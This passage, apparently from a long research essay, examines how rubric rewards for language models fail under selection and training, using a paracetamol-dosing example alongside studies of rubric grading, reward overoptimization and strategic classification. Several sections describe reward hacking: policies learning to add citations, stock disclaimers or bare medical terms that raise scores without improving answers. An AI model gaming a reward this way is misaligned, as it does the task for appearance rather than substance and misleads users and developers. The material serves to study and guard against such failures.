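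It starts from the claim that quality belongs to a work as a whole, whereas *a* quality is just one of the work's properties. We can grant this, since the function *f*<sub>t</sub> also gives a single value for the whole answer, and none of its arguments is the same thing as that value.

The next premise is that any list of criteria is a sample. Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from existing lists, and the collection was still incomplete. Graders therefore come across essays whose decisive merit isn't on the list, and some merits may be impossible to put into words. This is a good reason to think that rubrics leave things out, but the criteria they do include can still be part of quality.

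Criteria also interact. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and being strong on both criteria in a pair may add more, or less, than the two scores suggest. The paracetamol rubric has such an interaction between the warning and the maximum. The definition of a constitutive criterion allows for this, since a feature doesn't have to matter in every answer. Interactions are a problem, however, for adding up points. Sadler mentions alternatives from decision analysis, such as a conjunctive rule, under which a work must reach a minimum level on every criterion to qualify for a grade.

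Sadler does not take the final step, from "no list captures quality" to "no item is constitutive on its own". That step relies on an ambiguity in "on its own". No single item guarantees a good answer, and an item's value can depend on the rest of the answer, but the item can still be part of what makes the answer good.

Still, the argument has force for some tasks. Under Sadler's strict test, a list of criteria is sufficient only if nobody can find or create an outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but isn't of high quality. A rubric for short stories would probably fail both parts of the test. Some superb stories have no dialogue, for instance, so "has vivid dialogue" is a poor candidate for a constitutive criterion for stories in general. Sadler excludes tasks whose criteria cover everything quality means, such as a technical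 problem where a solution is judged only on whether it works, how efficient it is and how it handles difficult cases. The paracetamol question is closer to these tasks than to short stories.

The evidence in the paper comes mostly from conversations with university teachers and from earlier research on judgment. Some teachers find a work brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion, then adjust the separate marks until the total matches their overall impression. But Sadler accepts that this impression can be wrong. A mediocre essay can get a lower grade because the grader has just read several excellent ones, and knowing the student can also affect the grade.

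### Lawyers' rubric scores and lawyers' preferences

Yang and colleagues compared grading with a rubric to grading by pairwise preference. They used 30 legal tasks, with rubrics written by legal experts, from a private benchmark owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for each task at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompt set the level for six dimensions at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents with the rubric or compared them in pairs without it. The 51 lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

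| | Rubric scores | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Share of pairs in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that a method put the three levels in the intended order on every task. For the share of pairs, chance is 50%. The gap looks much larger in the first row because that figure pools many lawyers' judgments, so even a modest tendency to prefer the better document usually produces the right order. The second row shows how accurate individual judgments were.

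At first sight this is strong support for Sadler. But in 99.3% of the pairs the higher-level document was also the longer one, so Yang and colleagues ran a follow-up with 300 comparisons. They kept each excellent document and had the model rewrite its weaker rival to be longer. The lawyers had preferred the excellent document in 70.3% of these pairs, and now preferred it in only 43.7%. A simple model separates the part of the preference that goes with length, *L*, from the rest, *Q*:

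$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives about 13 percentage points for *L* and 7 for *Q*, so roughly two-thirds of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. The lawyers weren't necessarily mistaken, because a longer legal analysis may cover more, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker documents in other ways. But if they did favor length for its own sake, they were relying on an indicator that wasn't in any rubric. Graders can still use indicators when they grade a work as a whole, and their use is then harder to spot.

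The rubrics had a different weakness. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent and intermediate documents criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The excellent document scored higher in 14.1% of comparisons and lower in 10.5%. In five rubrics they examined closely, 67 of 84 items concerned one of the six dimensions, mostly completeness. The rubrics seem to have listed real parts of quality but covered depth, judgment and nuance less. That fits Sadler's point about sampling, and it doesn't affect whether the listed items are constitutive.

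With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rubric scores did worse still, with a rank correlation of −0.250. Penalties for faults such as invented or irrelevant material caused much of the problem. The average deduction grew from 1.9 points for intermediate documents to 3.0 for excellent ones. Without the deductions, the share of tasks on which excellent documents outscored intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%, while the lawyers' scores changed little. Invented material makes a document worse, so a criterion against it is constitutive. Either the excellent documents, which were longer, contained more faults, or the judge found faults that weren't there.

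## Regressional Goodhart: choosing among answers with imperfect criteria

Suppose a developer samples 100 answers to the paracetamol question and shows the user the one with the highest rubric score. On average, the winner will be worse than its score suggests, even though the developer has only chosen among the answers and hasn't changed any of them. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and a simple model shows how large this gap is.

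### Why the winner disappoints

Write the score as quality plus error:

$$M = G + X$$

The error *X* is whatever changes the score without changing the quality *G*, such as points for a citation or a lenient verdict by the judge. Suppose that *G* and *X* are independent and that each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

If an answer scores *m*, how much of that is quality? *G* and *X* have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so we should expect each to account for as much of the score as the other. Together they make up *m*, so

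$$E[G \mid M=m] = \frac{m}{2}$$

When the variances differ, quality's share of the score is its share of the variance:

$$E[G \mid M=m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\; m$$

The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The variances of *G* and *X* add, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, and the winning score averages 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Half of that, 1.77, is quality. A developer who could see quality directly would get an average quality of 2.51.

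Selection still helps a great deal, since an answer picked at random has an average quality of zero. A perfect grader would achieve the same gain of 1.77 by choosing among only 16 answers, so the error wastes most of the 100 samples, though most of the benefit of selection remains. The highest-scoring answer is still the best choice, because in this model a higher score always means higher expected quality, but its score of 3.55 overstates that quality.

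A better rubric reduces the loss. If the error's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, the gain from choosing among 100 answers rises to 2.24. But Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure avoids the effect entirely, and it is worst among the highest-scoring answers. In the model with equal variances, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 among all answers but only about 0.30 among the 1% with the highest scores.

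### Heavy-tailed errors

The classic experiment on this subject found something worse than a disappointing winner. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer, as a stand-in for human judgment. They then optimized answers against smaller models trained to imitate the large one. As the pressure increased, the large model's score for the resulting answers first rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection the curve was

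$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model usually writes, and *α* and *β* depend on the smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues noted that independent, normally distributed error can't explain the fall, and they mostly blamed extremal Goodhart.

Independent error can make expected quality fall as the score threshold rises if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of quality, the expected quality of answers above the threshold returns to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. Nearly every answer with an enormous score then has that score because of an enormous error, which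 is unrelated to its quality. If the error's tail is light enough, expected quality keeps rising with the threshold as long as better answers exist.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Their results for independent error include these cases:

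| Quality | Error | Average quality as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off (weak) |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average (strong) |

The last two cases differ in how far answers overshoot the threshold. A poor answer needs a larger error than a good one to reach it. If the error is exponential, poor and good answers that reach the threshold overshoot it by the same expected amount. If the error follows a power law, the expected overshoot grows with the error needed, so among the top scorers the worse answers tend to have higher scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that under such conditions a developer needs a correlation of 0.99995 between score and quality to select the top 1% safely.

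All these cases assume that the error is independent of quality, which is doubtful for rubrics. A model that doesn't know the dose may write a longer, more hedged answer and earn more of the minor points. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. In one of their examples, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when quality is low, so strict selection pushes quality toward its minimum instead of its average. They use "strong" only for this outcome. They call the normally distributed case "benign" because quality keeps rising even though the correlation among the top scorers goes to zero.

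Rubric scores have a ceiling, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe in their theorem. The two reward models they tested also had no obvious heavy tails. A milder version is still possible. Suppose one answer in 1,000 gets full marks through a judging error, and no answer deserves them. Best-of-10 selects such an answer about 1% of the time, best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time, and best-of-10,000 almost always does. If these answers are no better than average, the extra sampling makes the user's answer worse.

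### Selecting for a citation

Take a new batch of 100 answers to the paracetamol question, of which 50 are good. Of the good answers, 80% cite a source, and so do 30% of the bad ones. If the developer keeps only answers with a citation, 40 good and 15 bad ones remain, so the share of good answers rises from 50% to 73%:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{cited}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.73$$

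The gain is useful, even though a citation does nothing for the person with back pain. But the developer loses ten good answers that happened to have no citation, possibly including the best one.

More selection doesn't add much. Suppose the developer samples *n* answers from the same model, picks one with a citation if there is one, and otherwise picks any of them:

| Answers sampled | Chance that the chosen one is good |
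|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 62.5% |
| 4 | 70.7% |
| 8 | 72.6% |
| 100 | 72.7% |

Among eight samples, at least one answer nearly always has a citation, and the citation can't help the developer choose between answers that both have one. Sampling another 92 answers is therefore practically useless but harmless, which makes this a weak form of Goodhart's law. The 73% also depends on the model's current behavior, which would change if a policy learned to add citations to everything.

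Several indicators together can do better than one. Suppose a second feature was as common as the citation among good answers and among bad ones, and occurred independently of it within each group. Then 88% of the answers with both features would be good. A third such feature would raise the share to 95%. Real indicators probably overlap more than this, since a model that writes in a formal style may add citations, caveats and headings together.

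Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, build a reward on this idea. They treat each criterion like an exam question, with a difficulty and a "discrimination", which is how sharply the chance of passing rises with the quality of the answer. The reward is the level of quality that best explains the pattern of verdicts. They argue that a criterion's points reflect how much it should count, not how informative its verdict is. Averaged over four datasets, a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria when trained on this reward than when trained on the usual weighted sum.

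The method assumes that all criteria reflect one shared quality, as a reflective model in social science does, so it suits indicators better than constitutive criteria. A criterion that is only loosely related to the others has little influence on the reward, however much it matters to the person asking. The warning about the cold remedy may be such a criterion.

### Selecting for a warning

Now suppose that 80 of 100 answers state the correct maximum and 60 include the warning, that the two are independent, and that an answer is good if it has both. Then 48 answers are good. Keeping only the 60 with the warning raises the share of good answers to 80%, not much more than the 73% achieved with the citation. But every answer kept is certain to include one part of what the person needs. The developer also knows that the bad 20% fail to state the correct maximum, and can remove them by requiring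 it too. With the citation, the developer would still not know what was wrong with the bad 27%.

To see where error can still come from, treat quality as a simple sum for a moment. Let *v*<sub>j</sub> be what a constitutive feature is really worth, *w*<sub>j</sub> its points in the rubric, *c*<sub>j</sub> whether the answer has it, and *ĉ*<sub>j</sub> the judge's verdict. Let *U* be the value of everything good or bad that the rubric doesn't list. Subtracting quality from the score gives

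$$X = \sum_{j}(w_j - v_j)\,c_j \;+\; \sum_{j} w_j(\hat c_j - c_j) \;+\; \sum_{i} w_i \hat c_i \;-\; U$$

where *j* runs over the constitutive criteria and *i* over the indicators. From left to right, the terms stand for wrong weights, the judge's mistakes about constitutive features, the points for indicators, and unlisted components. A rubric of constitutive criteria lacks the third term. If it also had the right weights, a perfect judge and a complete list, the error would be zero. (Quality isn't really a sum, because constitutive features interact, and this adds error of its own.)

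The unlisted components are probably the hardest to remove. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) models the true reward as a function of hidden criteria and argues that a developer should uncover all of them. Faults are especially easy to leave out because an answer can be wrong in so many ways. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on their mostly presence-based rubrics, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also contained more incorrect claims, although the analysis doesn't establish that the rubrics' imbalance caused this.

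Wrong weights can change which answer wins. If the rubric gave ten points for spelling the drug's name correctly and five for the warning, an answer that spelled the name correctly but omitted the warning could beat one that included the warning but misspelled the name, even though both features are constitutive. The judge's mistakes can also reverse the order. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes how an answer that omits a required action can match or beat one that includes it if the first gets credit for a generic statement.

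### When every answer passes, or none does

Suppose that training has gone well and all four sampled answers to the paracetamol question now include the correct maximum and the warning. The advantages in GRPO would then look like this:

| Answer | Met in addition to maximum and warning | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | pharmacist | 0.60 | −1.15 |
| Q | source | 0.65 | −0.73 |
| R | source, limitations | 0.80 | +0.52 |
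| S | source, limitations, headings | 0.90 | +1.36 |

The update makes answers with a source and a stock disclaimer more likely. It makes answer P less likely, although P is the only one that makes a suggestion that might still protect the person. As before, points that every answer earns cancel out, so deleting both five-point rubric items wouldn't change any advantage.

Writing the advantage criterion by criterion shows how much each one contributes. If *p*<sub>j</sub> is the share of answers in the group that meet criterion *j*, and *W* is the total number of points, the advantage of answer *i* is

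$$A_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,(c_{ij} - p_j)}{W \cdot \mathrm{std}(r)}$$

*CompoWorld* (2026) uses this form in its analysis. Researchers call a criterion saturated if every answer meets it. Raising its weight doesn't help, because *c*<sub>ij</sub> and *p*<sub>j</sub> are both 1, so the weight multiplies a difference of zero.

The effect sets in gradually. If the criteria vary independently, a criterion worth *w* points that a fraction *p* of answers meet adds *w*²*p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total score. A five-point warning that 98% of answers include adds 0.49. A three-point citation that half of them include adds 2.25, so it has more than four times as much influence on which answer wins.

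The term is also zero if no answer meets the criterion. If P, Q, R and S all lacked the warning, each score would be 0.25 lower and the advantages would be the same. So training favors citations and disclaimers equally whether all the answers include the warning or all omit it. If all include it, the problem corrects itself when a sampled answer omits the warning, because the criterion then varies again and that answer falls five points behind. But if all omit it, there is no answer with the warning to reinforce, as *CriPO* (2026) also points out.

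Both situations are common. *RuACT* (2026) tracked 122,768 cases of a criterion applied to a group of answers while Qwen3-4B trained on medical questions. Every answer met the criterion in 35.7% of the cases and none did in 25.2%, which left about 39% that the policy could learn from. Sometimes every answer in a group receives the same reward, so the policy can't learn from the group. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that alternated between answering prompts and writing rubrics. This happened in 27% to 32% of its groups at checkpoints up to step 800, and in 44% by step 1,000.

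None of these figures separates constitutive criteria from indicators, so we can't tell from them which kind tends to saturate first. Indicators may. In the training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers improved much faster on disclaimer criteria than on criteria for specific assertions. Once every answer has a disclaimer, its presence no longer affects which answer is chosen. But style can still affect the choice where it varies. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a judge used rubrics to compare a concise, better answer with a worse one. When the worse answer was longer or had more formatting, the judge generally picked the better one less often, most noticeably on chat and safety prompts.

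The remedy depends on whether few answers meet the criterion or none do. If few do, giving the criterion more weight can help: CompoWorld's reweighting raised its evaluation score from about 0.70 to 0.75. If none do, the model first has to produce an answer that meets it. In *RuACT*, putting such a criterion into the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1.1% to 91.3%, so the model could meet the criterion but hardly ever did when the prompt left it out.

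In RuACT's tests, a separate judge found differences in quality among the answers for 71% of the saturated criteria. The method therefore splits a saturated criterion into narrower ones that share its weight. For example, "Warns that the cold remedy counts toward the total" might become "names the ingredient to look for on the package" and "explains how to add up the doses". Both would help the person, so the policy would again be learning from differences in substance. With this splitting, the reward agreed with the separate judge's ranking 60.8% of the time, up from 57.7%.

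### Telling excellent answers from great ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that such fine distinctions among strong answers are where a reward most needs to be accurate. Their starting point is a known result about training with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If *π*<sub>0</sub> is the original policy and *r* the reward, the best policy under the penalty is

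$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A smaller *β* means a weaker penalty and so more optimization pressure. Because the reward is in an exponent, the highest-scoring answers get most of the probability. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *β* is 0.1. After training, the top tenth of answers by reward has 63% of the probability, and the bottom half has less than 1%.

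Misranking the worst answers therefore does little harm. Suppose quality also runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5 before training. If the reward ranks every answer correctly, training raises the average to 0.90. The average still reaches 0.90 if the reward reverses the order of the worst half, but only 0.60 if it reverses the order of the best half. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward can misgrade most answers and still guide training well, as long as it ranks the best ones correctly.

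Their remedy was to refine rubrics by comparing strong answers. GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone. It then looked at two answers, identified what distinguished them, and added or revised criteria accordingly. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the final version used great answers from a wider range of models. For each version, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of the stronger Qwen3-8B:

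| Rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

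The accuracy columns show how often the rubric preferred the same answer as GPT-4.1. Ties counted as wrong, and two strong answers can easily meet the same criteria, so a rubric can score below 50% without doing worse than a coin toss. The first rubric's low accuracy on strong pairs is what we'd expect if many of its criteria were saturated.

In longer training runs, models trained on the first rubric or on one refined with a single pair peaked early and then got worse. Rubrics refined with diverse pairs of great answers delayed the decline until late in training but didn't prevent it.

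The win rates support the argument, but GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so a bias toward some irrelevant feature could have affected both. Using one model for both was a deliberate choice to remove any mismatch between rubric writer and judge. The score on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. Accuracy on strong pairs can't fully explain the win rates, because the diverse pairs gave the best win rates with slightly lower accuracy than the four great pairs.

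The procedure also looks for any feature that distinguishes two answers, whether it is constitutive or only an indicator. In one medical example, two great answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer state that urgent imaging is necessary to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer did, and stating this is plainly part of a good answer for a patient with serious symptoms. If the two had differed only in their citations, the same procedure could have added a criterion for citations.

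## Causal Goodhart: producing the sign without the quality

When the developer kept only the answers that cited a source, the share of good answers rose from 50% to 73%. Suppose the developer instead adds "according to the NHS" to each of the 45 answers without a source. All 100 answers now earn the three points, and the average score rises by about 0.07. No dose has changed, so only 50 of the 100 cited answers are good.

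Keeping the cited answers is selection, which takes the answers as they are. Adding the phrase is an intervention, which sets one feature and leaves the rest alone. Researchers in causal inference write *do*(*I* = 1) when someone has set *I* to 1 rather than merely observed it:

$$P(\text{good} \mid I=1) \approx 0.73, \qquad P(\text{good} \mid do(I=1)) = 0.50$$

A developer who adds citations and expects 73% good answers has run into the causal form of Goodhart's law. How much a citation still reveals depends on which answers get the phrase:

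| Uncited answers that get the phrase | Share of good answers among the cited |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Half, good and bad alike | 58% |
| All | 50% |
| Only the bad ones | 44% |

If only the bad answers gain a citation, a citation becomes evidence of a bad answer, because the ten answers still without one are all good. This could happen if a model cites a source mainly when its confidence in the dose is low.

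### Three ways to break the link

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three causal cases by where the intervention takes place.

One is an intervention on a shared cause. A model that opens the NHS page is more likely to get the maximum right and also more likely to name the NHS. If the developer makes the model open the page for every question, the answers improve and more of them name the NHS. But the citation loses most of its value as a sign, because the remaining differences between answers have other causes, such as misreading the page. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests go up, but a student's score on one then predicts less about their score on the other.

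A developer can also intervene on an intermediary, something that lies between the quality and the measure. A thorough answer to the paracetamol question is long because it covers the maximum, the cold remedy and the lower dose for light adults, and a long answer needs headings. Length is therefore the intermediary between thoroughness and the rubric's item on headings. If the developer requires 800 words, every answer will have headings, including those that reach 800 words through repetition.

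Metric manipulation is the crudest case, like a teacher changing the grades. A model can earn the three points for limitations by ending every answer with "this is general information", without considering anyone for whom 4,000 mg is too much. Adding "according to the NHS" works the same way.

The citation item can belong to different cases, depending on whether the model reads the page or just types the name. Manheim and Garrabrant also point out that causal Goodhart doesn't require a mistake about the original relationship. The 73% figure was correct for the answers the developer had observed, but adding citations made it obsolete.

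### Why the warning keeps its value

In the earlier batch of 100 answers, keeping only the 60 with the warning gave a share of 80% good answers. Now suppose the developer adds the warning to the other 40 instead. All 100 answers have it, and the 80 with the correct maximum are good. Writing *W* for the warning,

$$P(\text{good} \mid W=1) = P(\text{good} \mid do(W=1)) = 0.80$$

Intervention gives the same share as selection, and it yields 80 good answers instead of 48 because the developer throws nothing away.

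The warning criterion is constitutive, so it makes no difference whether a careful model, a template or a training run puts the warning in the answer. A citation, however, is linked to the correct dose only through something else, such as reading the cited page, and a policy can add the citation without doing that.

But this immunity covers only the part of quality that the warning itself makes up. A constitutive feature can also be evidence of other features, and that evidence is as fragile as any indicator. Suppose 57 of the 60 answers with the warning have the correct maximum dose, but only 23 of the other 40 do. Selecting answers with the warning now gives 95% good answers, while adding the warning to every answer still gives 80%. The 15-point difference arises because selection also favors answers with the correct maximum, whereas adding the warning leaves the maximum unchanged. Even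 so, adding the warning raises the number of good answers from 57 to 80, while adding citations did not raise it at all.

The argument also assumes that the judge reads the criterion correctly and that the addition doesn't displace anything. For example, a template that replaced the sentence about the maximum with the warning would ruin a good answer. The argument is less secure for contributory criteria such as headings, because adding them helps only some answers.

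### Whether reinforcement learning selects or intervenes

Best-of-n is selection, because the user always gets an answer that the unchanged model wrote. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, but it also counts as selection in the idealized solution for training with a penalty, where each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. If the reward is just the three points for a citation, all cited answers get the same factor, so 73% of them remain good however strong the optimization.

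A real policy doesn't store a separate probability for every answer, though. The same parameters produce "according to the NHS" after a right dose and after a wrong one. As a simple model, suppose the policy writes good content with probability *p*, then adds a citation with probability *q*<sub>g</sub> if the content is good and *q*<sub>b</sub> if it is bad. The expected number of points is

$$3\,\big[\,p\,q_g + (1-p)\,q_b\,\big]$$

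Training can increase the expected reward by raising any of the three probabilities. At the start, with *p* = 0.5, *q*<sub>g</sub> = 0.8 and *q*<sub>b</sub> = 0.3, the slope for each is 1.5 points. The slope for *p* is 3(*q*<sub>g</sub> − *q*<sub>b</sub>), so early updates do favor good content. Once the policy always cites a source, that slope is zero and the reward no longer depends on the dose.

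So training can begin partly as selection and end as intervention. How much quality improves along the way depends on whether the policy learns the sign or the quality faster. It will probably learn the sign faster, because it can use the same phrase for every question but has to learn the right dose for each drug.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model than best-of-n does. They measured this distance by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a divergence of only about 10. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the last one, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Despite the extra distance, the two methods' curves for true quality looked fairly similar at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached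 a higher peak in true quality.

Gao and colleagues also treat causal Goodhart as a generalization of the regressional form. Their example is answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers are longer. A reward model that has learned to prefer length picks longer answers that are no better. The citation example suggests that choosing the longer of two existing answers may still help, because it may be more informative, while padding an answer doesn't.

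### Rewarding causes and rewarding signs

Researchers in strategic classification study the same problem with people, who change their behavior once they know how an institution will score them. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the example of a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants respond by contributing more. The company gets better applicants if contributing makes people better programmers, but only more contributions if good programmers merely tend to contribute more.

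For a scoring rule *f* and an outcome *Y*, such as programming skill, they define improvement as

$$I(f) = E[\,Y \text{ after people adapt to } f\,] - E[\,Y\,]$$

A rule with a positive *I* encourages improvement, and any other rule encourages gaming. *Y* changes only when one of its causes changes, so whoever designs the rule needs to know which features cause *Y*.

Miller and colleagues formalize this intuition by proving that designing good incentives is at least as hard as causal inference. Their proof uses a hypothetical procedure that can solve any incentive problem, meaning that it either finds a rule that brings improvement or reports that none exists. If two variables, A and B, have a direct causal link in an unknown direction, the procedure can be used to look for a rule that improves B when people can change only A. It finds a rule if A causes B and reports failure if B causes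 A. Repeating this for each link reveals the direction of every one, which observational data generally can't do. The proof assumes that some change in a cause can always improve its effect. Miller and colleagues conclude that attempts to design good incentives without causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed, not that the task is impossible.

A rubric writer needs an experiment to find out whether headings help readers, or whether rewarding citations makes a policy look things up. The writer can skip most of this work for constitutive criteria, because it doesn't take an experiment to tell whether the warning is part of a good answer.

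The rule that rewarding causes brings improvement and rewarding signs brings gaming has an exception, which Miller and colleagues prove with an example. A reward for a mere sign can still bring improvement if the cheapest way to produce the sign is to improve the outcome. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, work out a simple case. A person can spend a fixed budget on a cause of the outcome or on faking the sign, and the cost of each rises with the square of the change. If one unit of outcome adds *α* units to the sign, the share of the budget that goes to the cause is

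$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}$$

With *α* = 3 the share is 90%, and with *α* = 1/3 it is 10%. Their real-life example is a recommendation letter for a PhD program. The letter doesn't make anyone a better researcher, but applicants can hardly change its content except by doing better research.

A citation works like such a letter only if it is hard to fake. If the judge accepts any name, typing "NHS" is enough. If the judge opens the cited page and checks the figure, the easiest way to earn the points may be to read the page, which would also correct the dose. The comparison with people is loose, since a policy doesn't weigh effort before acting. The nearest equivalent to low effort is a change that happens quickly in training.

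### What gaming can reveal

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) argue in *Gaming Helps!* that such responses can be useful to whoever designs the score. They imagine a university whose records show that high-school grades and the make of car parents drive to the visit day both predict success. The records alone can't show which of them affects success. If the admissions formula rewards grades, applicants study harder and do better at university, so grades still predict success. If it rewards cars, families rent expensive ones, and cars become a weaker predictor. When the university refits its formula to the new data, cars lose their weight. For a simple linear model, they prove that repeated refitting identifies the features that affect the outcome.

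A developer could learn about citations in the same way. After a training run that rewarded citations, only 50% of the answers with citations would be good, and the item would be due for removal. But the university sees how its students perform, whereas a developer who has only rubric scores would see the scores rise and notice nothing wrong. Someone therefore has to measure quality by other means, such as by having physicians read a sample of the answers.

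The method also requires that people really change their features. Bechavod and colleagues exclude deceit, such as cheating in an exam, because faking a feature never affects the outcome, whichever feature it is. For rubrics, the equivalent is an answer that gets credit for a warning it doesn't contain. Warning points would then rise while quality stayed flat, so a constitutive criterion would look like a worthless indicator.

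Yan and colleagues deliberately use people's responses by rewarding one feature at a time. Under certain assumptions about costs, *n* rounds are enough to map all the causal links among *n* features and the outcome. The paracetamol rubric has six items, so this method would take six training runs. Editing the answers directly would be far less work.

### Editing answers before any training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes such an experiment. The researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one kind of change at a time, and recorded how the rubric reward moved. This is like the intervention test, except that it measures the change in the score instead of the change in quality. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average changes were:

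| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Deleting the most important advice barely lowered the reward, since a paraphrase alone moves it by about one point. If the effects are additive, an answer that loses its key recommendation and gains one medical term scores more than six points higher than the original. The medical rubrics had roughly 30 criteria each, so with equal weights each criterion would be worth about 3.3 points. On that scale, naming an item raised the reward by the equivalent of two criteria, while deleting the advice lowered it by less than a third of one.

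Many of these criteria concern real medical content and would probably count as constitutive if an answer had to explain that content. A bare name was apparently often enough to pass. The name is then only a sign that the answer deals with the matter, and adding it is metric manipulation. (Policies that the researchers later trained on this reward did score higher on rubrics while doing worse on physicians' criteria.)

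The researchers repeated the experiment with 300 training prompts in each of four domains. They also tried adding correct and relevant material that no criterion asked for:

| Domain | Name an item | Add unrequested material | Naming edits that left the reward unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 37 of 300 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 66 of 300 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 71 of 300 |
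| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | 195 of 300 |

Naming an item had no detectable effect in writing or science. The science criteria require work that naming an item can't replace, such as deriving a threshold energy from a conservation law. This supports the idea that a criterion is hard to game when the only way to meet it is to do what it describes. But the science rubrics also averaged only 7.5 criteria, against 27 to 32 elsewhere, and included penalties. The experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric's form.

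Adding unrequested material raised the reward in every domain, and in medicine the increase was three times as large as for naming an item. Presumably the judge counted some of the material toward criteria that the answer had missed. Readers can learn something from this material, so it is more than an empty sign. But it also lowered the pass rate on a separate redundancy check, which required answers to include only helpful material. The rate fell by 25 to 38 percentage points, compared with 17 to 29 for naming an item.

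The experiment shows which changes would raise the score, but not which ones a policy will learn. Deleting key advice does not raise the score by itself, so training does not directly reward removing it, but it also gives little reward for including it.

### How often citations support their claims

A citation is an informative sign only if it tends to come with a correct claim. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek use sources in conversations donated by 613 users and in tests with 1,000 prompts. They split answers into individual claims and had language models check each claim against the web pages. In a sample, the models' judgments agreed with those of human annotators 93% of the time.

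Between 30% and 46% of all claims had support from the citation directly after them. This is a share of all claims, so it doesn't mean that most citations were wrong. Other claims had support from a source cited elsewhere in the answer, or from a search result that the answer never cited. Upwards of 15% to 20% had no support in any of these pages. Invented web addresses were rare, at 1% to 2%.

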